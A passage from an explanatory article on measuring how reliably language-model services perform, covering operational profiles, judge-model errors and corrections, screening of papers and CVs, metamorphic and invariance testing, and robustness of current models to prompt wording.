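| Unrecognised charge | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Late fee | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Refund for a cancelled service | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Closed account | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All disputes | 100% | | 2.1% |

The total is below 2.5%. But if the company knows only that closed accounts make up between 3% and 12% of disputes, and that any increase comes at the expense of unrecognised charges, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.7%. The total stays below 2.5% as long as closed accounts make up less than about 9% of disputes, so the company only needs to find out whether their share is below that level. It could instead send closed-account disputes straight to staff. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow for the same kind of uncertainty by treating the shares as probability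 distributions, which widens the range of the final estimate.

Privacy rules may prevent the evaluators from reading the conversations. Staff who already have access could sort them and pass on only the counts, but the evaluators would then have no real wordings to test with. Published statistics on how people use AI systems are another source, but they cover users of general-purpose assistants and provide little information about one company's customers. If several quite different profiles remain plausible, the company can calculate the failure rate under each and base its decision on the highest. If even that is impossible, Zhao thinks the right conclusion may be that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

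### Deciding whether an answer failed

GPT-4o scored 55.2% on RACE-H, which is odd because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions. The larger model may be worse at them, or the marking may be wrong, for example because the program did not recognise the format of its answers. Anyone planning to rely on the figure should read some of the failed answers first.

The oracle, used to decide whether an output is a failure, may be an answer key, a human rater or another language model. Human raters disagree, and Zhao notes that their preferences may differ from those of the people who will use the service. User complaints are a poor substitute because not everyone who notices a mistake reports it.

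Answer keys contain errors too, and these matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 2% of the tasks, a system that actually fails on 1% will appear to fail on nearly 3%, and most of its recorded failures will be due to errors in the key. Evaluators can find these errors with fairly little work by checking every recorded failure by hand. This won't reveal cases where the system's answer matches a wrong answer in the key, so they should also check a random sample of the recorded successes.

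Faults in how a benchmark was built can be harder to spot. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a benchmark in which models pick out the relevant papers for 24 reviews of software engineering research. In two reviews, every paper was relevant, so a model could not wrongly include one. Including these two raised the models' average precision, the share of selected papers that are relevant, by 5 percentage points compared with the average for the other 22.

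Few companies can pay experts to mark thousands of conversations, so many use a model as the judge. Zhao cites evidence that such judges can favour answers because of their position, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. The wording of the instructions can also affect a judge's decisions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took judging instructions from earlier research and had a model write four rewordings of each. In one version, for example, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable", and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers checked that the rewordings kept the intended meaning. Five judge models then marked answers from 12 datasets across different types of judging task, for a total of 825 combinations.

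Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. When a judge marked the same answers five times under the same instructions, agreement was 0.89. Under the five different wordings, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or an average of 0.40 in its results table. Ten human annotators who worked from the same set of wordings reached 0.80, far above either figure for the models.

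Judges did better on more concrete tasks. Agreement averaged 0.69 on whether a source supported an answer, compared with 0.26 on the overall quality of a dialogue. But even on a set of factual questions, changing the wording of the judge's instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place among four systems, and Qwen3p6-Plus between first and fourth.

Most of the judges were older models. Subasic and colleagues use a comparison with GPT-5.1 to argue that newer models have the same problem, but the comparison measures how closely GPT-5.1's verdicts matched GPT-4o's. It doesn't directly measure how much GPT-5.1's verdicts change with the instructions.

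Their remedy is to run the judge with all five wordings and keep a verdict only if more than half of the runs agree on it. On a dataset that compares texts for similarity of meaning, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.63. However, part of the improvement may come from leaving out cases without a majority, which are likely to be the difficult ones. On tasks with more than two possible marks, about 41% of cases had no majority. A company that wants a failure rate should send those conversations to a human marker rather than discard them, since they may contain a good share of the failures.

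With only two possible verdicts, a judge using the original wording matched the majority in 94.7% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the judge would catch failures in a service where they are rare. If 3% of conversations fail, a judge that passes every conversation is right 97% of the time but catches no failures. The company needs to know separately how many failures the judge catches and how many good conversations it wrongly flags.

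### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the company knows these two rates, it can correct the observed failure rate. Let p be the true share of failures, s the share of them that the judge catches, and a the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of conversations that the judge flags is then

q = ps + (1 − p)a,

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a).

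Suppose the judge flags 6% of the conversations, catches 80% of true failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable conversations. The true failure rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. Of 1,000 conversations, about 39 are failures, and the judge catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 acceptable conversations, so almost half of its flags are wrong.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of acceptable conversations, the corrected failure rate is 2.6%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the corrected rate is 5.1%. An error of ten percentage points in the share of failures caught has a smaller effect, moving the estimate to 3.4% or 4.5%. The false-alarm rate usually matters more when failures are rare, because there are many more acceptable conversations to flag by mistake. The billing company could not show a failure rate below 2.5% with this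 judge's uncorrected verdicts, since the judge would flag 3% of the conversations even if the assistant were perfect.

To measure the judge's error rates, experts can mark a random sample of the conversations it flagged and another of those it passed, then weight the results by each group's share of all conversations. A second model judge can't replace the experts, because both judges may make the same mistakes. If the error rates differ between kinds of dispute or between languages, a single correction for all customers will be wrong for some of them. The uncertainty in these measurements should widen the confidence bound on the failure rate.

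### Screening research papers and job applicants

Researchers writing a systematic review try to find every study on a question, which can mean sorting through thousands of titles and abstracts for the few that are relevant. Some now give this job to a language model. Madeyski and colleagues point out that the model's two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Keeping an irrelevant paper wastes a little of someone's reading time, but if the model discards a relevant one, the review may lose that evidence for good.

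They therefore recommend that researchers who want to use a model in a particular review set a limit on lost evidence, the share of relevant papers that the model discards, before testing. The limit should come from the people who will bear the consequences, and it can be looser for a broad survey of a field than for a formal review. The researchers then test the model on a random sample of the papers. If lost evidence exceeds the limit, they change the instructions or the model, or screen the papers themselves.

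One review with 9,695 papers, of which 515 were relevant, shows why accuracy is the wrong basis for this decision:

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant papers lost | Papers left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 402 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 2,228 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 1.9% | 8,103 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine models tested, but it discarded nearly two-thirds of the relevant papers. Discarding every paper would have given slightly higher accuracy, at 94.7%. GPT-4o kept 296 more relevant papers than Claude did, but it also left 1,530 more irrelevant ones to read, or about five for each additional relevant paper.

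These models are no longer current, but choosing a limit would raise the same difficulty with newer ones. A team that could tolerate losing 10% of the evidence could use GPT-4o and save more than three-quarters of the reading. With a limit of 5%, it would have to reject GPT-4o and could use GPT-4.1 nano, which saves only a sixth of the reading and might not be worth the effort. A team that picks its limit after seeing the table will be tempted to choose 6% so that it can use GPT-4o.

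The team also has to decide how to count papers that the model fails to classify. Some evaluations leave them out, which can make a model look better than it is. Madeyski and colleagues would count them as kept for a person to check, because that is what would happen in a real review.

Whether a model passes also depends on when the team counts the lost papers. In one test that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT-4 discarded 16 of the 64 papers that human reviewers had kept after reading the abstracts. Only two of the 16 still counted as lost evidence after the reviewers had read the full texts. If the team counted losses at the abstract stage, the model would fail a 10% limit, although the damage to the finished review might have been small. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Madeyski and colleagues say that the field needs to know how many relevant papers are missed under the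 usual procedure with two human screeners.

In hiring, the right answer is much harder to determine because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, avoid this problem by defining the required service more narrowly. A model that screens CVs has to apply the employer's job requirements and screening rules, as a recruiter would. It may decide that an applicant's account of a past job is evidence of a required skill, but it may not waive the requirement, which only someone with the authority to make exceptions can do. An evaluator can then identify a failure from the CV and the rules alone.

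Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. For each job, they had a model write a CV that met all the requirements, then made versions with one to three required qualifications removed or preferred ones added. Specialists in the relevant fields reviewed the CVs, with an average agreement of 81% on which versions were suitable. The models judged the CVs in six ways, including a decision to shortlist or reject, a score out of 100, and a checklist of the qualifications present.

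For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the complete CV an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed. But when it had to choose between shortlisting and rejecting, it shortlisted every version every time. Whether this is a failure depends on the employer's rule, so the employer can't evaluate the system until it has written that rule down. If "required" means that nobody proceeds without the qualification, the model failed each time it shortlisted the weakened CV. If the employer only wants stronger applicants to rank higher, the scores met that requirement.

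A claim therefore has to specify the form of judgement as part of the version it covers. An employer can't infer how a model will shortlist from its scores, and the same score can mean different things from different models. The score cutoff that best reproduced a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A checklist doesn't guarantee good results either. When three required qualifications were missing, MiniMax-M3 detected the missing evidence 26% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87% of the time.

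These percentages are not failure rates for any real employer, because Roy and colleagues built the CVs to isolate the effect of particular qualifications, and real applicants won't lack those qualifications in the same proportions. An employer would need a profile of its own applications, and separate limits for wrongly shortlisting and wrongly rejecting people. Recruiters will notice many of the unsuitable applicants who get through, but they don't normally see the CVs that the system rejects. To measure wrongful rejections, the employer has to have people check a random sample of those CVs against the rules.

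## How tests of invariance work

Tests of invariance check whether a model's answer stays equivalent after a task-preserving change, meaning a change to the input that leaves the task and its acceptable answers the same. For example, if a screening model rejects a CV and then shortlists the same CV with its sections reordered, the employer can tell that at least one decision breaks its rules, even without knowing whether the applicant is qualified.

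Let x be an input, f(x) the model's answer and A(x) the set of acceptable answers. A change t preserves the task if

A(t(x)) = A(x).

A model is invariant under a set T of such changes if, for every input x and every change t in T,

f(t(x)) ≡ f(x),

where ≡ means "is equivalent to". If the task is to choose a label, the two labels have to be identical. If the model answers in its own words, "$5" and "You owe five dollars" are equivalent. Nobody can try every input and every change, so a test only provides evidence about the changes the evaluator tried.

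Some tasks have several acceptable answers that aren't equivalent. If a customer asks for one way to pay a bill, the model might answer "by card", then answer "by bank transfer" when the customer rewords the question. The model has violated invariance, but both answers are acceptable. For tasks like this, the company should check that every answer is acceptable instead of checking that they all match.

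### Changes that should alter the answer

A model that replied "$5" to every question about fees would pass any test of invariance. Evaluators therefore also need tests in which the right answer changes in a known way. Suppose a company charges $5 for each full week that a payment is late, and a customer pays eight days late, so the fee is $5. If the evaluator changes eight days to fifteen, the answer should become $10. If she adds that the late fee does not apply to this customer's plan, the answer should become $0.

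She can also write a test without working out the new answer. Paying later never reduces the fee, so the fee for 15 days can't be lower than the fee for eight. This test is weaker, because a model that answers $5 both times will pass it. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, combines both types of test. It rewords a question about a natural hazard and checks that the answer stays similar, then changes the hazard or the place and checks that the answer differs. A wrong answer about the new place would still count as different, so passing the second test shows only that the system responded to the change.

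### Metamorphic relations

All these tests use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication. For two inputs it is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

The input relation Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a rewording of x₁", and the output relation Rₒ might be "the two answers are equivalent". The model violates the rule when the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but its answers don't satisfy Rₒ.

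Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, uses squaring to explain why a test of invariance needs no answer key. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for 12.7 and −12.7 is faulty. The tester can tell this without knowing that the right result is 161.29. Similarly, if a model gives a fee of $5 for one wording of a question and $10 for another, at least one answer is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, and someone still has to check that the two questions are equivalent. But once an evaluator has written a rule, she can apply it to thousands of questions that have no answer key.

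The method comes from conventional software testing. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from those a program appears to have passed, which testers usually set aside. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking that a route is the shortest is impractical on a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. In the example, a faulty program gives a distance of 34 for one journey. Chen and colleagues expose the fault by testing the reverse journey and two shorter journeys along the same route, whose distances should add up to 34.

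The reversal rule fails if the network has one-way streets, and language has similar exceptions. Swapping the names in "Is Nicole related to Heather?" keeps the meaning the same, but swapping them in "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" changes it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives both examples and introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester draws up a table with abilities, such as handling negation, names and typing errors, in the rows and types of test in the columns. One column is for invariance, another for changes with a known effect, and a third for simple examples with known answers.

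Ribeiro and colleagues used unlabeled tweets about airlines to try CheckList on commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is. Replacing one place name with another changed the Google service's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The services date from 2019, and the percentages come from tests designed to expose weaknesses, so they don't measure how often the services fail in ordinary use.

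*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark built to compare 30 models, which made invariance a standard measurement alongside accuracy. HELM makes mild changes to each question, such as misspellings and different capitalisation, that occur in everyday typing, and records the lowest score the model gets on any version. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6% on the original questions and 38.9% when only the lowest scores counted.

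Liang and colleagues found it much harder to write changes that alter the answer, because each one needs a new correct answer. They used sets of altered questions written by other researchers, which existed for only two of HELM's tasks. They also left long pieces of writing out of the invariance tests, since it is hard to specify how an ideal summary should respond to a change in its source.

### Building a test for one billing question

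Suppose the billing company wants to test its assistant on this question:

"My bill was due on 1 May and I paid it on 9 May. The late fee is $5 for each full week a payment is late. What is my late fee? (A) $0 (B) $5 (C) $10 (D) $40"

The evaluator starts by choosing changes that might occur in use. Here are five:

| What changes | New version | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I paid on 9 May, but my bill was due on 1 May. You charge $5 per full week late. How much is the fee?" | B |
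| Format | The same text, with each option on its own line and numbers in place of letters | 2 |
| Order of options | (A) $40 (B) $10 (C) $0 (D) $5 | D |
| Irrelevant sentence | Adds "My neighbour uses your company too." | B |
| Language | "Mi factura vencía el 1 de mayo y la pagué el 9 de mayo. El recargo es de 5 dólares por cada semana completa de retraso. ¿Cuánto es mi recargo?" | B |

Next, someone who knows the tariff should answer every version without seeing the assistant's answers. This will reveal any changes that accidentally altered the task. If the rewording leaves out "full", a reader might count the second week as soon as it begins and get $10. If the dates are written as 1/5 and 9/5, an American reader will take them for 5 January and 5 September. Adding "I have been a customer for ten years" matters if the company waives fees for loyal customers.

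Software can estimate how similar two texts are in meaning by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close the lists are. Zhao warns that a high similarity score does not prove that a change has preserved the task. The version without "full" would probably score as almost identical to the original.

The evaluator then runs the original question and the new versions with the same model, instructions and settings. She uses a fresh session for each run so that one answer can't influence the next. She also runs the original question several times to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. If the answer changes in 4% of these reruns and in 5% of runs with a new wording, the wording has made little difference.

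Comparing the answers is easy here if the program compares the amounts rather than the option letters. If it compares letters, it will report a violation when the assistant correctly moves from B to D after the options are reordered. It will also pass an assistant that always chooses B.

Free-text answers are harder to compare. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a testing tool, LLMorph, that uses embeddings to score the similarity of two answers and by default treats them as equivalent at 0.8 or above. In one test, a passage stated that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. GPT-4o was asked what features glaciers form, and was told to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it gave no answer. It correctly answered "unknown". After LLMorph added some random spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

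Finally, a person reads the violations. Some are mistakes by the assistant. Others occur because the change altered the task or the program failed to recognise two equivalent answers, and the evaluator should correct the test before running it again. Even a genuine violation may be hard to fix because, as Terragni points out, the cause may lie inside the model, where the company can't correct a line of code as it could in ordinary software.

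### Measuring how much the answers change

If someone has marked the answers, the evaluator can measure correctness as well as agreement. Let n be the number of questions, each with an original version (version 0) and several changed ones. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy on version j, written Aⱼ, is the average of cᵢⱼ over all questions. Common measures of invariance are:

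| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ratio of accuracies | A₁ / A₀ |
| Share of changed answers | (number of questions where f(t(xᵢ)) is not equivalent to f(xᵢ)) / n |
| Accuracy on all versions at once | (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ |
| Accuracy on the worst version | minⱼ Aⱼ |
| Accuracy weighted by use | Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ, where wⱼ is the share of users who write version j |

The ratio of accuracies is easy to calculate but can hide a lot of change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 80 again after a rewording:

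| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

The ratio is 80/80, or 1.00, the same as if the rewording had no effect, but the model lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, so at least 20% of its answers changed. The share could be as high as 30%, because the model may also have replaced one wrong answer with another on the ten questions it got wrong both times. It answered only 70 questions correctly both times, but from the two accuracies alone, that number could be anywhere from 60 to 80. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research on rewording for reporting only overall changes in accuracy, which conceal instability on individual questions.

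With more versions, the measures can differ further. Suppose the company asks the assistant 100 questions in the original form and with each of the five changes, and gets these made-up results:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of use, company 1 | Share of use, company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 40% | 25% |
| Reworded | 82% | 35% | 20% |
| Different format | 84% | 10% | 5% |
| Options reordered | 78% | 0% | 0% |
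| Irrelevant sentence | 80% | 12% | 10% |
| Spanish | 66% | 3% | 40% |

The model's accuracy is lowest on the Spanish version, at 66%. The share of questions it gets right in every version can't be higher than this, and it will be lower if the model gets some questions right in Spanish but wrong in another version. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right in every version, that share is 60%.

HELM's measure takes the model's lowest score across the versions of each question, then averages those scores. When answers are marked either right or wrong, this average is the share of questions the model gets right in every version. It differs from the lowest accuracy on any single version across all questions, although people could easily call both "worst-case accuracy".

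Accuracy on all versions at once also depends on how many versions the evaluator tries, because each one is another chance to fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which studies how rewording affects factual answers, counts failures under one rewording separately from questions where at least one of five rewordings causes a failure. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of causing a failure, the first figure would be 5% and the second about 23%. An evaluator who reports the second kind of figure should also report the number of rewordings, or readers can't compare it with other results.

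Customers care more about how often the assistant will correctly answer questions asked in their own way. The weighted accuracy is about 82% for company 1 in the table and 76% for company 2, where 40% of customers write in Spanish. The order of the options does not affect either figure, since both companies' apps always show them in the same order. The 78% for option order would matter if either company redesigned its app and changed that order.

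Zhao calls this weighted approach local probabilistic robustness. For a demand d, such as a particular billing question, he writes Kᵤ(v | d) for the share of a user population u that expresses it as version v. If s(v) is the probability that the assistant gives an acceptable answer to that version, the local probabilistic robustness for the demand is

R(d) = Σᵥ Kᵤ(v | d) × s(v).

The failure probability for the demand is then 1 − R(d), and the company can weight it by the operational profile as before.

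The shares in Kᵤ are hard to determine. Zhao suggests looking at how customers have edited their own questions or asking people to express the same request naturally. A model can produce any number of rewordings, but they don't show how often customers would write each one. If the shares remain uncertain, the company can base its decision on the least favourable plausible set, as with an uncertain operational profile. For example, a company that knows its customers resemble those of one of the two companies in the table, but not which one, would have to assume 76%.

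Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. If the company tests the assistant on a random sample of real messages, the sample already includes customers' misspellings and odd phrasings in roughly the right proportions. Lowering the assistant's score further to account for poor robustness would make it seem less reliable than it is. The company may still want invariance tests because they help engineers find which changes cause failures.

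### False alarms in a large trial

Cho and colleagues have done the largest study of metamorphic tests on language models so far. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks, and implemented 36 of them in LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks, making about 560,000 comparisons. The models violated the relations in 18% of comparisons on average, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, 14%. All three models are now old, so the study is more useful for judging the method than for judging current models.

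The researchers then read a sample of 937 violations (the paper's results section says 967) and judged about 62% of them to be genuine faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Hermes 2 made many of the changes, and the researchers did not formally check them. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Other false alarms came from the comparison, which sometimes treated two equivalent ways of saying "unknown" as different. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a disagreement about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, although both were right.

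A violation rate of 18% is therefore not a failure rate. Multiplying it by 62%, which gives about 11%, isn't a sound way to estimate the failure rate either, because Cho and colleagues read three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. A relation that the models rarely violated counted as much in the sample as one they violated often. A company can estimate the number of genuine violations in its own test by reading a random sample of all the violations.

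Choosing the relations carefully also helps, because the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A company could try a relation on a few hundred questions, read a few dozen of the violations and keep the relation only if most of those are genuine.

Repeating the test won't remove the false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violations nine more times each, and 62% recurred in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness in the models' answers is not a major concern. However, a violation can also recur because the test itself is faulty. For example, a misspelling that destroys the question will do so in every run. Among the violations they had read, 46% of those caused by a faulty change to the input occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine ones.

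False alarms matter less when a company compares two versions of its own system. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations suited to their product, run them whenever the model or its instructions change, and watch whether the violation rate rises. The comparison works as long as the share of false alarms stays about the same. If the new version writes longer answers, similarity scores may fall even though the answers are just as good, so someone should read a sample of violations from both versions before concluding that the update made the system worse.

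### Steady answers that are wrong

Metamorphic tests also miss many failures, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Cho and colleagues used questions that already had answer keys, so they could compare the two methods:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of comparisons, but the model also violated the relation in only 10% of comparisons, so the metamorphic tests flagged about a quarter of the wrong answers. Some answers counted as wrong may have been acceptable, because the automatic comparison with the answer key also made mistakes. But one of the four tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has only three possible answers and so needs no similarity score, and even there the tests flagged only about a fifth of the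 wrong answers.

Invariance tests can still be useful when an answer key exists. For the 11% in the table, the original answer was right, so an evaluator using only the key would have found nothing wrong. The models may have failed on the changed version, although some of these violations were false alarms.

A model can answer consistently and still perform poorly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions and found that some models were highly consistent across the versions but often had low accuracy. Choosing among those models by consistency alone could therefore have meant picking one of the least accurate.

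Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report a related result for ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured a different kind of agreement, between what a model produces and how it later judges its work. For example, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then asked the same model to answer the new version. A self-consistent model chooses that option.

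They compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed medical errors. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. On a self-consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.2 was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

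The study was observational and covered only ten models, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent makes it less accurate. Some other difference between the models could explain the result. Within a single model, higher self-consistency on a medical topic did not predict more mistakes on that topic. The association across models also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of their 12 tests, which measures whether a model will endorse its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A model that readily approves its own work would score well on this test and might also overlook what is missing from its medical advice.

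The finding is still a good reason not to assume that consistent answers are correct. If the billing assistant applies the late-fee rule incorrectly, it may give the same wrong amount for every wording and in both languages, then confirm that amount when asked to check it. To find such mistakes, the company needs someone who knows the tariff to mark a random sample of the answers that stayed the same.

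## How steady current models are when wording and context change

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt, the text a model receives, could greatly affect its performance. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure to show how much superficial choices can change a score. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that models did worse on school maths problems when the numbers changed or an irrelevant clause was added. The models tested in the 2023 and 2024 studies are now obsolete. More recent models still lose accuracy when the wording or format changes, typically a few points for the strongest, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss is real.

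### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, along with six open models that anyone can download. They altered the prompts in four ways. They misspelt, split or merged words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o reword the questions. For each kind of change, this table gives the loss from the most damaging version, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks:

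| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors and spacing changes lowered every model's scores, including those of the two commercial models. The table shows only the worst version of each change, so an ordinary misspelling has a smaller effect. Misspellings alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about two points. On Qwen3 8B, some pairs of changes lowered MMLU accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

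Tests that use paraphrased questions may understate how much performance drops in real use. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model that rewords a question may also tidy it into standard language that is easy for other models to process, which customers don't do. On the other hand, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but its average loss from three damaging word-level changes only fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

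Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the changes to the prompt. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, p̄ the average of these shares, and n the number of questions. The share of the variance due to the prompt is

Π = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n p̄(1 − p̄)).

A question adds nothing to the numerator if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time. On this measure, the prompt accounts for about half the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds because each version ran only once, so they include any random variation in the answers.

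Π can rise even when a model's answers are no less stable, so a deployer could easily misread it. Suppose a model always answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, always gets five wrong, and gets the other ten right in half their versions. Its accuracy is 90% and Π is 28%. If a new model also gets three of the five hard questions right, its accuracy rises to 93%, but Π rises to 38% because fewer questions are consistently wrong. The same ten questions are unstable in both models. On MMLU, the prompt accounts for more than half the variance, which Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute to many models now doing about equally well.

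### Rankings that hold and rankings that change

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers many more models but only one kind of change, the wording of the question. It tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each question five times, and the answer options and their order stayed the same.

Paraphrasing hardly changed the models' rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than about one pair of models in 20 changed order. Yet most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. For 15% to 30% of the questions, the average model also gave different answers to some of the six versions.

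The drop in scores may have been small, because the study counted a model as doing worse if its original score lay above the usual spread of its scores on the paraphrases, and with thousands of questions that spread is narrow. Some models may also have seen the original questions in training. If they partly remembered the answers, their original scores were too high and their scores on the paraphrases were a fairer measure of their ability. The evidence for this is weak, because although older benchmarks tended to show more drops, there were only six benchmarks and the correlation was not statistically significant. A company that writes its own test questions avoids the risk that models saw them in training.

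Romanou and colleagues found rankings much less stable. A single change altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. The two results are compatible because the 34 models in the larger study ranged in average accuracy from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for a paraphrase to reverse them. The six models were closer in ability, and two such models can change places if one's score drops slightly more than the other's. The type of change also matters. Quotation marks and blank lines disrupted the ranking most, and the larger study did not include them. A deployer who has narrowed the choice to three good models is also comparing models of similar ability, and shouldn't expect their public ranking to hold for its own prompts.

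Oddly, six of the 34 models, from several developers, have almost identical scores on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. They would get such scores if the scoring procedure recorded the same option for every question. The procedure took the model's most likely next word or symbol as its answer instead of letting it write one out, and some models may not have started their answer with an option number. This may be why some of the most consistent models in the study had low accuracy.

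### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, and others search its answer for a fixed pattern. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model expressed it differently. If a new instruction leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", its score may fall even though its choice hasn't changed.

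Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions around each question. They scored the answers both with the usual rigid methods, where these existed, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points under rigid scoring and half a point with Gemini as the judge.

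The rankings also became more stable. For the four open models in the study, this table gives the average correlation between the rankings under different instructions, where 1 means the order never changed:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

These figures support the argument, but less fully than the paper's headline result for ARC-Challenge suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four models still changed a good deal when the judge scored the answers. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because stronger models are easy to separate from the rest. A rigid scoring method can also work well if it allows for different ways of writing an answer. On the MATH benchmark, software that recognises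 equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

An automated judge that accepts too many wrong answers could make a model look steadier than it is. To check for this, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. The people's verdicts closely matched the judge's. But by the people's marking, only 73% of the questions had a model right under all 12 versions or wrong under all 12. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for GPQA Diamond.

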